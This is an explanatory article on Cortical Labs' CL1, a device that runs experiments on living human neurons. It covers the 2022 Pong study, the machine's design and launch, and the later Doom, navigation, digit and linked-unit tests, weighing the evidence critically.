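# The Cortical Labs CL1: a commercial computer built on living human neurons

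## Neurons on a chip and the 2022 Pong experiment

The CL1 is a boxed device that keeps human neurons alive on an electrode chip and lets software stimulate them and record their responses. The Melbourne company Cortical Labs has sold it since March 2025.

The company made its name with an earlier experiment, which Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues reported in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022). In it, a layer of neurons in a dish controlled the paddle in a simulated game of Pong. (By "sentience" they meant responsiveness to sensory impressions, which is not what most readers took the word to mean.)

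### Growing neurons and talking to them

The human neurons are grown from donated cells, not taken from a brain. A laboratory usually starts with blood or skin cells from an adult donor and resets them into induced pluripotent stem cells, which can turn into other cell types, including neurons. The human cells in the Pong experiment came from the foreskins of newborns, but the principle is the same.

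*Harnessing Intelligence from Brain Cells In Vitro* (Kagan, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) describes two main ways to turn stem cells into neurons. The slower method imitates embryonic development. Technicians add small molecules and growth factors in a set order, which produces a mixture of neurons and supporting cells called glia. The faster method forces the stem cells to switch on a gene, such as NGN2, that turns them more or less directly into neurons. This produces a purer population, which may be a drawback if the behaviour of interest depends on interactions between several cell types. In the Pong experiment, human cells grown by the slower method took 73 days to begin firing in synchronised bursts, while the NGN2 cells were active within two to four weeks.

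Neurons signal by firing, which produces brief electrical pulses called spikes. Researchers grow a layer of neurons, called a culture, directly on an electrode array, a chip with many tiny electrodes. The chip reads from the neurons by measuring the voltage at its electrodes thousands of times a second, and software counts a spike whenever the voltage swings well beyond the background noise. The chip writes to the neurons by sending a short pulse through an electrode, which can make nearby neurons fire.

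For the neurons to do a task, software has to translate in both directions. It encodes the state of the task as a pattern of stimulation and decodes the recorded spikes into an action. The set-up is a closed loop if that action changes the stimulation the culture receives next, and an open loop if the stimulation doesn't depend on what the neurons do.

Programmers often use reinforcement learning to train software to play games. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and adjusts itself to collect more reward, so programmers don't have to specify how to play.

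A dish of cells has no obvious equivalent. Karl Friston, a theoretical neuroscientist at University College London who co-authored the Pong study, said in remarks published by Medical Xpress (2022) that the cultures "have no sense of reward and punishment". Most of the ingenuity in the experiment went into working around this limitation.

Others had already tried to train cultured neurons. In their 2025 review, Kagan and colleagues count a 2001 study by Shahaf and Marom among the early demonstrations that neurons from embryonic rodents remain plastic in a dish, meaning their responses can change with experience. In 2008, according to Scientific American, Steve Potter's group reported learning and goal-directed behaviour in cultured rat neurons. Potter's dishes had dozens of electrodes, compared with thousands on the Pong chips.

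Hon Weng Chong, Andy Kitchen and Brett Kagan founded Cortical Labs in 2019. In their 2022 paper, they claimed to be the first to establish goal-directed adaptive behaviour in cultured neurons, which is hard to reconcile with Potter's result. The use of human cells, the much denser chip and the number of controls are easier to defend as advances.

### How DishBrain played Pong

Kagan told Michigan Public (2022) that the question was whether cells would change "in some sort of goal-directed way" once they received information about the outcome of their actions. The system the team built to find out, DishBrain, used a commercial chip with 26,400 electrodes on about eight square millimetres, of which it could record 1,024 at a time. On each chip sat roughly 800,000 cells from the cortex of mouse embryos, or about a million slow-grown human ones. (The NGN2 cultures, which appeared only in the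 later feedback tests, were smaller.)

The game was a simplified Pong with one paddle and no opponent. A ball bounced around a box, and a rally ended when it got past the paddle.

Eight electrodes in a "sensory" area carried the ball's position to the culture. The ball's vertical position relative to the paddle determined which electrode pulsed (a place code). Its distance determined the pulse rate (a rate code), which rose steadily from 4 pulses a second when the ball was at the far wall to 40 when it reached the paddle's side. In pilot studies with only the place code, at a fixed 4 pulses a second, rallies were shorter.

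The software controlled the paddle by comparing spikes from two "motor" regions elsewhere on the chip. More activity in one region moved the paddle up, and more in the other moved it down. The system counted the spikes and advanced the game every 10 milliseconds.

The designers fixed the regions in advance, so a culture whose cells had settled at random had no built-in tendency to fire in the right one. Without a correction, cultures that grew unevenly drove the paddle straight to one end, so the designers scaled each region's activity relative to a target of 20 spikes a second. They trained no decoder, so any improvement in play had to come from the cells.

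The recording electrodes also pick up stimulation pulses, which matters for judging the results because software can mistake the pulses for neural activity. In the pilots, Kagan and colleagues found that their first filter for these pulses was failing, so they replaced it with one that ignored all motor readings whenever the system sent a pulse.

As feedback after a hit, all eight sensory electrodes pulsed together 100 times a second for 100 milliseconds, always in the same way, and the game went on. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of stimulation at random electrodes and random times, at twice the usual voltage. After a pause, the ball set off again in a random direction.

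### Why random noise might teach anything

The choice of feedback came from Friston's free energy principle, a theory that self-organising systems act to keep their sensory input predictable. In its terms, the surprise of an input *o* is −ln *p*(*o*), where *p*(*o*) is the probability that the system's internal model gives to that input. An improbable input has a high surprise. No system can easily calculate this quantity, so the theory has it minimise an upper bound, the variational free energy:

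*F* = −ln *p*(*o*) + *D*

Here *D*, which is never negative, measures how far the system's current "beliefs" about the causes of its input are from the best ones available. ("Beliefs" is a technical term and doesn't imply thought.) A system can lower *F* by improving its beliefs, which shrinks *D*, or by acting on the world so that it receives more probable inputs.

In the dish, random noise follows each miss, and the culture cannot learn to predict it. The culture can make its input more predictable only through firing patterns that put the paddle in the ball's way, because hits are followed by regular input. If the theory is right, the culture should drift towards those patterns without any reward.

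Improvement at Pong would not show that the theory is right, though. High-frequency stimulation is known to strengthen connections between neurons, and random stimulation may well disrupt them, so the same feedback could improve play through ordinary synaptic changes. Kagan and colleagues suggest that this mechanism might underlie the principle, but it would explain the improvement equally well if the principle were wrong.

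The researchers also looked for surprise more directly by measuring the entropy (roughly, the unpredictability) of the spikes. As they had predicted, entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after the random noise. But in a later version where a silent pause replaced the noise, entropy per spike after a miss was even higher, and those cultures learned less. The researchers describe the findings as supportive but not conclusive, which seems fair.

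### How much the cultures improved

The main experiment covered 399 sessions. Human cultures played 138 of them (11 cultures) and mouse cultures 101 (9 cultures). There were three kinds of control:

- 80 sessions on chips that held only the nutrient liquid, with no cells
- 42 "rest" sessions, in which living cultures moved the paddle but received no stimulation
- 38 simulated sessions, in which random noise moved the paddle

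The team compared the first 5 minutes of each 20-minute session with the remaining 15. Only the human and mouse cultures got better, and in the later period both had longer rallies than every control group.

The 2022 text presents this mostly as significance tests, which say little about size. For the actual numbers one has to go to a follow-up by an overlapping team, Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues (2024), in *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency*, who used a somewhat larger set of DishBrain sessions (174 human and 110 mouse):

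| | Human, minutes 0–5 | Human, minutes 6–20 | Mouse, minutes 0–5 | Mouse, minutes 6–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits per rally | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Rallies with no hit at all | 54% | 49% | 53% | 50% |
| Rallies with three or more hits | 4.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% | 12.0% |

After the first five minutes of practice, average rally length rose by about 31% for human cultures, or one extra hit in every five rallies, and by about 19% for mouse cultures, or one extra hit in every seven. Each rally ends in exactly one miss, so the return rate can be calculated from these figures. It rose from about 39% to 46% for human cultures and from about 42% to 46% for mouse cultures, so both still missed more balls than they hit.

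Khajehnejad and colleagues report much larger "relative improvements" of 82% for human cultures and 51% for mouse cultures. They probably averaged the percentage changes from each session, which gives sessions with very poor starts a large influence on the result. The plain averages are a better guide, because one of the learning algorithms in the comparison showed a 22% relative improvement even though its average rally got slightly shorter.

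In the 2022 data, the human cultures started out performing significantly worse than the mouse cultures, the cell-free chips and the simulated noise. Kagan and colleagues suggest poor early control of the paddle, or perhaps exploration, as the reason. In either case, some of the human cultures' improvement only brought them up to the level of the controls without neurons.

It is hard to say exactly how much better than chance the human cultures played. The learning algorithms in the 2024 comparison scored between 0.69 and 0.77 hits per rally at the start, when they had barely trained, which gives a rough stand-in for chance. The human cultures' advantage over those scores is closer to 0.1 than 0.2 hits per rally.

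The 2022 paper also found that human cells slightly outperformed mouse cells by the end, and treated this as preliminary evidence that human neurons process information better. In the larger set of sessions, the difference near the end was a negligible 0.002 hits per rally.

### What the controls rule out

The data rule out some explanations that don't involve learning. Cell-free chips received the same stimulation and recording but showed no learning, so pulses leaking into the recordings can't alone account for the improvement. Kidney cells, which are alive but don't fire, showed no learning either. Simulated noise moved the paddle more than any culture did but produced no better play, so frantic movement doesn't explain the result. Sessions with more immediate misses had fewer long rallies, so the cultures weren't simply leaving the paddle in a lucky corner, which should have produced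 many of both.

A second experiment of 486 sessions tested whether the feedback mattered. Cultures played three sessions a day for three days under one of three conditions. The "stimulus" condition was the original game. In the "silent" condition, a pause without stimulation replaced the noise after a miss, and a hit no longer triggered a burst. In the "no feedback" condition, the culture still received the ball's position, but a missed ball bounced off the back wall and play continued.

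The team scored each session against the same culture's play at rest. Only the stimulus cultures improved within sessions. In the later period, the stimulus cultures did best, followed by the silent cultures and then the cultures without feedback.

So information about the ball's position was not enough, and some consequence of missing seems to be necessary. It is less clear which one, because the silent condition removed the hit and miss signals together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. In the no-feedback condition, the ball never restarted in a random direction, and this change to the game may partly explain the scores.

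The experiment lacked the most desirable control, in which a culture would receive the same bursts and noise, but at moments unrelated to its own hits and misses. If the culture still improved, that would mean strong stimulation was changing the network in some way that happens to help at Pong, and the culture was not learning from the results of its actions. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the statistics of stimulation differ between their conditions, and they list decoupled stimulation and delayed feedback as future work. Until somebody runs those tests, learning is a reasonable interpretation of the data but not the only one.

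The statistics also make the evidence look stronger than it is. For the human cultures, the reported probability of so large an improvement arising by chance is about 4 in 10 billion billion. It can be that small only if every session counts as a separate observation, but the 138 human sessions came from 11 cultures, and sessions from the same culture are likely to resemble each other. The effect may well hold up under a stricter analysis, since it appeared in both species and again in the second experiment.

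Over the three days of testing, the team found no significant change in performance from one day to the next, and the cultures appeared to start over in each session. Kagan and colleagues consider this unsurprising because cortical cells are not specialised for long-term storage, and they suggest trying other cell types. In this experiment, "learning" can therefore mean only a modest improvement within a session, mostly in the first minutes.

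## The March 2025 launch: the machine, its sale and its claims

DishBrain was a laboratory set-up that its builders ran themselves. The CL1 puts the neurons, their life support and a computer into a unit about the size of a shoebox, so that other people can run their own experiments.

### Inside the box

The new machine has far fewer electrodes than the old one. In Frazis's interview *Living computers* (2026), Hon Weng Chong, the company's chief executive, describes a glass chip with 64 electrodes, compared with 26,400 on the chip in the Pong experiment. About 60 are usable. (Refractor's *World's first "Synthetic Biological Intelligence" runs on living human cells*, a report on the launch, gives 59, probably because a few positions serve as reference points or go unused.)

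Kagan told Refractor that the older chip was opaque, so the team couldn't see the cells, and that charge built up wherever they stimulated, which harmed the cells over time. The new chip is "basically just metal and glass" and can draw out as much current as it puts in. The company traded a detailed view of the network for a more stable one. A typical unit now has more than 3,000 neurons for every electrode, and Chong acknowledges that the machine interacts with only a small portion of them.

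Most of the CL1 is life support for its neurons. Pumps circulate a nutrient liquid, and a filter holds back large proteins such as growth factors while letting glucose and waste through. The unit also controls the temperature and mixes oxygen, carbon dioxide and nitrogen. Acidity needs particular care, because the cells give off ammonia and even small changes in pH can kill them.

On its product page, *Introducing the CL1*, Cortical Labs says the machine can keep neurons alive for up to six months. Live Science's *World's first computer that combines human brain with silicon now available* misleadingly described it as a computer that "expires after six months". In *This Melbourne data centre runs on human brain cells*, Chong told Information Age that the company replaces the tubing every five to six months but has kept cells alive for 500 days. The tubing may therefore need replacing before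 the neurons die, and a laboratory that can grow neurons can presumably start again with fresh ones.

### From a line of Python to a spike

Hogan, Doherty and colleagues (2026), in *CL API*, describe the software that connects a user's program to the cells. (All of them work at Cortical Labs.) The user writes in Python, a common programming language, and can stimulate the culture with a single line:

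`neurons.stim(58, StimDesign(160, -1, 160, 1))`

This requests a pulse on electrode 58 of −1 microampere for 160 microseconds, then +1 microampere for 160 microseconds. Charge is current multiplied by time, so the first half delivers −0.16 nanocoulombs and the second half +0.16, which leaves no net charge. In its reference documentation, Cortical Labs limits users to 3 microamperes, 3 nanocoulombs and bursts of 200 pulses a second.

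The call takes about 3 microseconds. The request then passes to a field-programmable gate array, a chip with configurable circuits, which picks up new requests every 40 microseconds. The pulse starts 80 to 120 microseconds after the call unless the electrode is busy, in which case the request joins a queue.

The CL1 measures the voltage on every channel 25,000 times a second. It detects spikes on board and passes each one to the user's program with a time, an electrode number and three milliseconds of the surrounding voltage trace. The program can check for new spikes at the same rate and send another pulse in response, closing the loop. At top speed, it has about 33 microseconds to determine its response. By default, a program that takes longer stops with an error, which prevents late responses from going unnoticed in the data.

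An example program in Cortical Labs' programming guide responds to every spike with a pulse on the same electrode. In the sample output, the pulse comes five measurements, or 200 microseconds, after a spike on electrode 58. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) reports a delay of about 5 milliseconds for DishBrain. Hogan and colleagues put the delay at more than 60 milliseconds for earlier systems that relied entirely on languages like Python.

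Speed matters for some experiments because the connection between two neurons can strengthen or weaken depending on which one fires milliseconds before the other. It matters much less for a game like Pong, which DishBrain updated only every 10 milliseconds. Precise input doesn't guarantee predictable output, and Hogan and colleagues exclude "deterministic biological responses" from what they promise.

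People without a CL1 can test their programs on a simulator, which produces random spikes or replays recorded ones. These spikes don't react to stimulation, and Cortical Labs warns users to treat the simulator only as a baseline. It is therefore a useful control, because if a program does just as well on the simulator, the neurons aren't improving its performance.

### How many neurons it holds

Some reports, including TechRadar's *What a deal! You can now rent human brain cells*, say each CL1 has about 800,000 neurons. Others say 200,000. Cortical Labs also gives that figure in its 2026 video, as Tom's Hardware reported in *'200,000 living human neurons' on a microchip demonstrated playing Doom*.

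The lower figure better fits current machines. Chong says in *Living computers* that the company now typically grows about 200,000 neurons and used closer to 800,000 in its first paper. The higher figure therefore probably dates from DishBrain. A chip can hold 800,000, but smaller cultures are cheaper to reproduce and easier to understand.

The choice makes a large difference to the totals for the company's two server sites:

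| | At 200,000 per unit | At 800,000 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 20 units | 4 million | 16 million |
| Melbourne, 120 units | 24 million | 96 million |

IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* used the higher figure and compared the Singapore rack to a frog's brain. Even if that figure were right, the comparison would be misleading, because the rack's 20 cultures are not connected to each other as the parts of a frog's brain are. Chong says linking units into larger networks is still a research project.

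### Buyers and users

Cortical Labs launched the CL1 in Barcelona on 2 March 2025, during the Mobile World Congress trade show. Capital Brief's *Cortical Labs' push to commercialise biological computing* reports that the company brought 30 units, after six years of work and $10 million in funding.

The CL1 cost about $35,000, while Refractor put the price of the nearest comparable equipment at almost $85,000. Buyers also need the facilities and skills to grow human neurons, which rules out most programmers. Those programmers can instead use the company's Cortical Cloud to run code from a web browser on cultures that the company maintains. TechRadar gives a rental price of $300 a week.

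Little public evidence shows how many units outsiders have bought. *Melbourne Biotech's Living Computer Runs Doom and the Implications Go Far Beyond* (2026) reports that the company began shipping its first 115 systems in 2025 and charges $20,000 a unit for racks of 30, but it identifies no buyers. The company's own data centre in Melbourne, which opened in March 2026, contains 120 units, so many of the 115 may have gone there rather than to customers. Chong says that the buyers are typically research institutions that can already culture cells, but he does not name any or give figures.

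Cortical Labs opened its cloud service to early users in late 2025, including participants in a hackathon run by Stanford University. One of them was Sean Cole, a computer science student at the University of Sussex, who connected the neurons to the video game Doom. Chong also mentions someone who let neural activity influence a language model's choice of words, and another who connected a culture to a trading system, with results that were "not necessarily profitable". Outsiders can evidently operate the system, but these are experiments by curious people and provide little evidence of commercial demand.

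On 6 August 2026, the National University of Singapore, the data-centre company DayOne and Cortical Labs showed a rack of 20 CL1s to about 80 guests. The university's medical school, NUS Medicine (2026), announced that the neuroscientist Rickie Patani would supervise the growth of the cells. According to TechSpot, the Singapore project could expand in phases to as many as 1,000 units.

NUS Medicine attributes the hoped-for efficiency of such centres to "brain-like organoids", which are three-dimensional clusters of cells, but Chong describes the CL1's cultures as closer to two-dimensional. He said in the announcement that the aim was "to uncover the use cases" where biological computing has an advantage, and suggested drug discovery, humanoid robotics, cybersecurity and fraud detection. The Next Web, in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (2026), pointed out that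 the partners published no benchmark and no comparison with silicon on any workload.

Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) called the technology "years or decades away from challenging mainstream technology". Chong told Information Age that it is "not meant to replace traditional silicon".

### Whether it was the first

Launch coverage called the CL1 a "first" in several different senses. Live Science called it the first computer to combine human neurons with a silicon chip, which can't be right, since DishBrain had done so by 2022. Cortical Labs itself calls it "the world's first code deployable biological computer". *'Body in a box'* (Cuthbertson, 2025) reported the company's broader claim that it was the first commercial computer to run on living human brain cells.

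The main rival for the title is FinalSpark, a Swiss company whose Neuroplatform lets researchers run experiments on brain organoids over the internet. Fred Jordan and colleagues described the platform in May 2024, ten months before the CL1 launch, in a paper that Hogan and colleagues cite. The Next Web reports that it has 16 organoids. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, a 2026 survey from Dresden University of Technology by Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, lists the Neuroplatform and the Cortical Cloud as services that have widened access to the field.

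Cortical Labs wasn't the first to offer remote experiments on living neurons, but it has a better case for being first to sell a self-contained machine, with life support and a programming interface, that a laboratory can own. Hogan and colleagues make a narrower claim than the marketing does, arguing that earlier platforms, including FinalSpark's, lacked a well-defined interface that non-experts could use without losing precise control over stimulation. This claim about ease of use is plausible, but it comes from the people who built the interface.

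### Whether it learns faster than AI

LabOnline's *Biological computer could revolutionise medical sciences* (2025) described the CL1 as learning "at a faster rate than purely silicon-based AI", and Mitchell's *Cortical Labs launches CL1, the first biological computer* (2025) reported much the same. Refractor went further, relaying the engineers' view that the CL1 "completely outpaces" the chips used to train language models such as ChatGPT.

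The best evidence for these claims is an August 2025 journal article by Khajehnejad and colleagues, which develops their 2024 comparison. It uses recordings from DishBrain, not the CL1, playing Pong, so its results don't apply to language models.

The study compared the cultures with three reinforcement learning algorithms. DQN learns to estimate how much reward each possible move will eventually bring, while A2C and PPO learn more directly which moves to make. Cultures played about 69 rallies in an average 20-minute session, so the researchers gave each algorithm 70 rallies to learn from. They trained 150 copies of each algorithm from different random starting points, then rescaled every run to 20 minutes. The graphs therefore make the playing times look equal, but the researchers matched only the amount of practice, not computing time or energy.

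With so little practice, both human and mouse cultures made significantly more hits per rally in the last 15 minutes than each of the three algorithms. Other measures were less one-sided, and in one version of the test A2C had significantly more long rallies than the human cultures.

This is an advantage in sample efficiency, meaning how much a learner improves from a given amount of experience, and it does not imply a higher final level of play. When Khajehnejad and colleagues let the algorithms train for tens of thousands of rallies, all three kept improving and eventually overtook the cultures. Ten thousand rallies would take a culture about two days of continuous play, but software can simulate the game much faster. Nobody has shown that the cultures would keep improving with more practice, and in the original experiment they did not improve significantly from one day to the next.

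The comparison may also have put the software at a disadvantage. The researchers tested the algorithms with images, four numbers or two numbers as input, because learning from images might take more practice than learning from a few numbers. As they describe it, the four-number version gave the algorithms only the change in the positions of ball and paddle between two frames, not the positions themselves. The two-number version gave the ball's position without the paddle's, whereas the cultures received the ball's position relative to the paddle. Both versions also used networks with no hidden layers, which can do little more than add up weighted inputs. If those descriptions are exact, poor results with the simpler inputs are not surprising and don't rule out that having to learn from images handicapped the algorithms in the image version.

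The result also depends on which algorithms the cultures were compared with. Khajehnejad and colleagues did not test most of the algorithms designed to learn from less data, leaving them for future work. They did test one program based on active inference, an approach related to the free energy principle, and found that it learned faster than the standard algorithms. Some of the cultures' advantage may therefore come from how the standard algorithms learn rather than from anything unique to living cells.

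In *Living computers*, Chong says that biological systems need up to 5,000 times less data in some cases. This study doesn't support so large a figure, because tens of thousands of rallies are roughly 140 to 1,400 times as many as 70. He also says that 20 minutes at 100 frames a second is about 1,200 frames, but it is 120,000.

### Whether it can replace animals in drug testing

Karl Friston, who co-authored the Pong study, told IEEE Spectrum that the CL1's main benefit was not to computer science, according to Slashdot's *World-First Biocomputing Platform Hits the Market*. Cortical Labs' other main pitch was to medicine. It advertises the machine as "an ethically superior alternative to animal testing" that also delivers more relevant human data.

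Kagan was more careful when he spoke to Refractor. He hoped to replace "significant areas" of animal testing, but called such testing "unfortunately still necessary". He argued that most drugs for neurological and psychiatric diseases fail in clinical trials, and that neuron cultures could reveal effects that other tests miss. The argument has some merit, because human neurons avoid some of the differences between species, and giving a culture a task lets researchers test whether a drug changes how the network responds to feedback, as well as how often it fires.

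But a layer of neurons has no liver to break a drug down and no other organs for the drug to damage, so at best it could replace animals in some tests of what a compound does to brain cells. Even in those tests, a drug's effect has to be distinguishable from the ordinary differences between cultures, and Khajehnejad and colleagues list reproducibility across cell preparations among the remaining challenges. To justify "more relevant", the company would need to show that its cultures predict a drug's effects in patients better than animals do.

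Silvia Velasco, a stem cell researcher at the Murdoch Children's Research Institute who did not work on the CL1, told the Australian Broadcasting Corporation that it would be "a missed opportunity" not to use a system that might help cure devastating brain diseases, Live Science reported.

A more basic problem, Kagan said, is that his team doesn't yet know what a good culture should contain. The faster way of growing neurons produces a culture too uniform to resemble a brain, and with the slower way the team often can't say exactly which cells are in the mixture. This is a serious problem for drug testing, because a researcher who doesn't know which cells are in the dish will struggle to explain why a drug changed the cells' behaviour.

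## What the neurons have been shown to do since the launch

At the launch, the published evidence of learning came from DishBrain. Tests on the CL1 itself followed in 2026, starting with a video game and ending with 15 linked machines. In all of these tests, software handles both the cells' input and their output, so a good score alone doesn't show what the cells contributed.

### Doom

In February 2026, Cortical Labs posted a video in which about 200,000 neurons controlled the player in the 1993 shooting game Doom. The player wandered through corridors, fired at enemies and died often. Alon Loeffler of Cortical Labs said the neurons play "a lot like a beginner" (Buntz, 2026, *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*).

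The project's documentation, DOOM Neuron, sets out how the system takes each turn:

1. An encoder, which is a small artificial neural network on an ordinary computer, looks at the state of the game and chooses how fast and how strongly to stimulate each group of electrodes.
2. The CL1 delivers the pulses and counts the spikes that follow.
3. A decoder multiplies the spike counts by a set of weights. This gives a score to each of 54 combinations of moving, turning and shooting, and the system picks one, favouring high scores.
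4. The game returns a reward or penalty, and the culture receives feedback stimulation.

After every 2,048 turns, the PPO algorithm adjusts the encoder and decoder to make rewarded choices more likely. The encoder, the decoder and the cells can therefore all change with practice.

Sean Cole, who built the system, warns in *doom-neuron*, the notes to his public code, that an optional decoder with an extra layer "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it begins to work out how to play instead of translating what the neurons do. He adds that random spikes from the simulator might be the cause. Buntz applied the warning to the whole demonstration, but the filmed run used a simpler decoder that could only add up weighted spike counts, with no bias (a constant that would let it favour some actions regardless of the spikes). In an ablation test, Cole replaced the spikes with random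 numbers or zeros, and the system learned nothing.

Cole concludes from this that "the CL1 is doing the learning", but that doesn't follow. If every spike count is zero, the decoder gives every action a score of zero whatever its weights are, so all 54 actions stay equally likely and PPO can't improve the policy. Random numbers also give the decoder no information about the game. The ablation shows that this information reaches the decoder through the cells, but a length of wire would pass the same test. The encoder would learn what to send down the wire, the decoder would learn how to read it, and cutting the wire would stop the learning.

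A better test would replace the cells with a stand-in that responds to stimulation as they did at the start but never changes. If play improved just as much, the cells weren't learning. Another option is to freeze both the encoder and the decoder and see whether play still improves. Cole says that rewards rose after he froze the encoder, but he gives no figures, and the decoder keeps training by default, which may explain the rise.

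Buntz (2026), in *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, ran Cole's code with no living cells. The 601 runs were single episodes, about ten from each random starting point. In the larger batch, 27% of episodes passed a modest score threshold with the "intact" signal, compared with 7% with random numbers and 8% with zeros. The agent never killed anything.

Buntz takes the gap as a sign that the signal matters, but accepts that it can't show that neurons learn. The gap appeared even when there were no neurons, which weakens the case for learning more than Buntz acknowledges.

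The intact signal probably came from Cortical Labs' simulator, whose spikes don't react to stimulation. If so, it carried no information about the game, and the gap must have another cause, such as the size of the numbers reaching the decoder.

According to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, the neurons and the algorithm together outperformed the algorithm alone, but the article gives no scores. If "alone" means the version without spikes, that algorithm received no information about the game, and a fairer comparison would be with the same algorithm connected directly to the game.

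### Finding food on a grid

A navigation study from May is better evidence, because nothing in its software learns during a run. Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, put a simulated agent on a six-by-six grid, where it had to find food by following an odour. (The team came from Cortical Labs and Honda Research Institute Europe.) At each step the agent could go forward, turn left or turn right. A sensor reading *x* was −1 if the odour was strongest to the left, 0 if it was strongest straight ahead, and +1 if it was strongest to the right or behind. The encoder turned the reading into a pulse rate:

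*F* = *F*min + (*F*max − *F*min) × (*x* + 1) / 2

With a range of 4 to 40 pulses a second, the culture received 4 a second for left, 22 for ahead and 40 for right or behind, always through the same electrodes. The decoder measured activity in three other regions of the chip, one for each action, and selected the action whose region was most active relative to its resting level. As in Pong, the culture received regular bursts after a rewarded step and random pulses after any other. To do well, it had to fire mostly in one region in response to slow pulses and in another in response to fast ones.

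Most settings didn't achieve this. Over about 4,000 hours, the team tried 1,296 combinations of pulse rate, strength, length and game speed on 16 cultures. They retested the 64 most promising on 10 other cultures, and 12 consistently beat the controls. The best cultures scored 1.18 times as much as a DQN in a single episode of 150 steps, and 1.25 times as much in five episodes of 30 steps with rests in between.

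For the five-episode version, the team also measured how often the chosen action matched the sensor reading. Choosing at random would give 0.33.

| | Episode 1 | Episode 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% by score | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Top 5% | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Top 10% | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Bottom 1% | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| No cells | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Top 1%, left and right swapped | 0.33 | 0.41 |

The chips without cells show that the electronics can't solve the task alone. But they are a poor baseline for chance performance, because they did far worse than random choice would. The decoder may have repeated one action because it had few spikes to count.

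As another control, Zhou and colleagues took the recordings from the best runs and matched the three regions to the three actions in the five other possible ways. Average agreement across these five fell from 0.32 to 0.29, which they read as evidence that the learning depends on the correct matching. But this average had to fall once agreement under the correct matching rose, whatever caused the rise. Exactly two of the six possible matchings pair the most active region with the right action, so the six agreement rates always add up to 2. When the rate for the correct matching rises from 0.39 to 0.53, the average of the other five must fall from (2 − 0.39)/5 = 0.32 to (2 − 0.53)/5 = 0.29.

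When the matching swaps left and right, about two-thirds of the upward trend remains. Most of the improvement therefore came from going forward at better moments, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, and less from telling left from right.

Choosing runs by their score probably inflates the result. If stimulation pushed each culture's responses in a random direction, some cultures would drift towards the right answers and others away from them. Sorting by score would then produce a top group that improved and a bottom group that declined, as in the table, even if no culture learned from feedback. The top 1% is also small (about 13 sessions at most, if five cultures each ran 256 trials), and nearly all its improvement came in the last episode.

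Zhou and colleagues chose the 64 settings on one set of cultures and saw learning again on another, so luck in the first set is unlikely to explain the learning. But they picked the final 12 settings and the top 1% from the same trials that produced the headline results. Running those 12 settings on new cultures and reporting every session would settle whether those results were due to luck. Like the Pong experiment, the study lacks a control with feedback unrelated to the cultures' actions.

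The DQN was a modest baseline. It had eight hidden units and learned from each experience only once, whereas a DQN normally stores its experiences and reuses them. The team tried about 9,500 settings, but the DQN still needed at least four times as many episodes to match the cultures. With up to 200 times the original training, it levelled off at around 0.75 of the maximum score. The cultures' advantage was again in sample efficiency. Since the sensor has three readings and the agent has three actions, a table of nine numbers could hold everything there is to learn, but Zhou and colleagues did not include a learner that uses such a table in the comparison.

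### Telling digits apart

The digit test has the advantage of coming from outside the company. In *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026) worked from Dresden, using the Cortical Cloud to test whether a culture in Melbourne could help distinguish handwritten zeros from ones.

The team shrank each image to 16 squares and assigned an electrode to each square. In the most successful version, a square's brightness set the spacing of pulses in a short burst, and the decoder used how soon each electrode recorded a spike. The team trained the decoder on the culture's responses without giving feedback. Then they froze the decoder, showed the culture 1,000 digits over about three hours, and followed each answer with feedback stimulation.

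The best session reached 95.6%, but the trained decoder had already reached 91.9% before the culture received any feedback, so learning by the cells accounts for at most 3.7 percentage points. The rest comes from zeros and ones evoking different responses, which is useful but doesn't require learning. A simple program might do as well on the 16 brightness values without neurons, but the team reports no such comparison.

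Even the 3.7 points are uncertain, because they come from the best of 55 sessions with burst encoding, all on one culture. In all four other combinations of encoding and decoding, accuracy was lower with feedback than before it, in one case falling from 85.9% to 62.1%. Because a frozen decoder is fitted to the cells' earlier responses, any change in the cells can lower accuracy as easily as raise it. With four digits, accuracy fell to 50.6%, compared with 25% for guessing. Schottlender and colleagues present their figures as evidence about one culture and plan to repeat the work on others.

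### A robot dog and 15 linked machines

In October, Cortical Labs moved from simulated agents to a physical one. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells*, reports that a culture steered a robot dog towards a target on a simple map. Kagan, by then the company's chief executive, called it "a simple demonstration". Nield gives no success rate and no comparison with a robot steered at random, so the demonstration adds little to the navigation study. (McRae (2026), in *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs*, covers the dog alongside a Braille-reading experiment, but that one used organoids at the University of Bristol.)

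Later that month, at a conference in Washington, the company presented HIVE, a system of 15 linked CL1s. Edwards (2026), in *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers*, gives the company's figures for a grid navigation task, as shares of the maximum score:

| | Score |
|---|---|
| DQN | about 32% |
| Best single CL1 | 40% |
| Several CL1s choosing moves together | about 70% |
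| Specialist groups of CL1s | about 80% |

The ratio of 40 to 32 is 1.25, the same as in the five-episode navigation test, so the DQN may well be the same small network with the same 150 steps of practice. With more training, that network reached about 75%, level with HIVE. A fairer comparison would also pool several DQNs, since combining learners often helps software too.

In a separate test of symbol recognition, linking seven units raised accuracy from about 80% to 99%. Simple voting could account for most of this. If seven units each answer correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least four are right is

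0.115 + 0.275 + 0.367 + 0.210 = 0.967

where the terms are the chances of exactly four, five, six and seven correct answers. A majority vote would therefore score about 97% without any unit influencing another. A system that gave more weight to the more reliable units could do better still.

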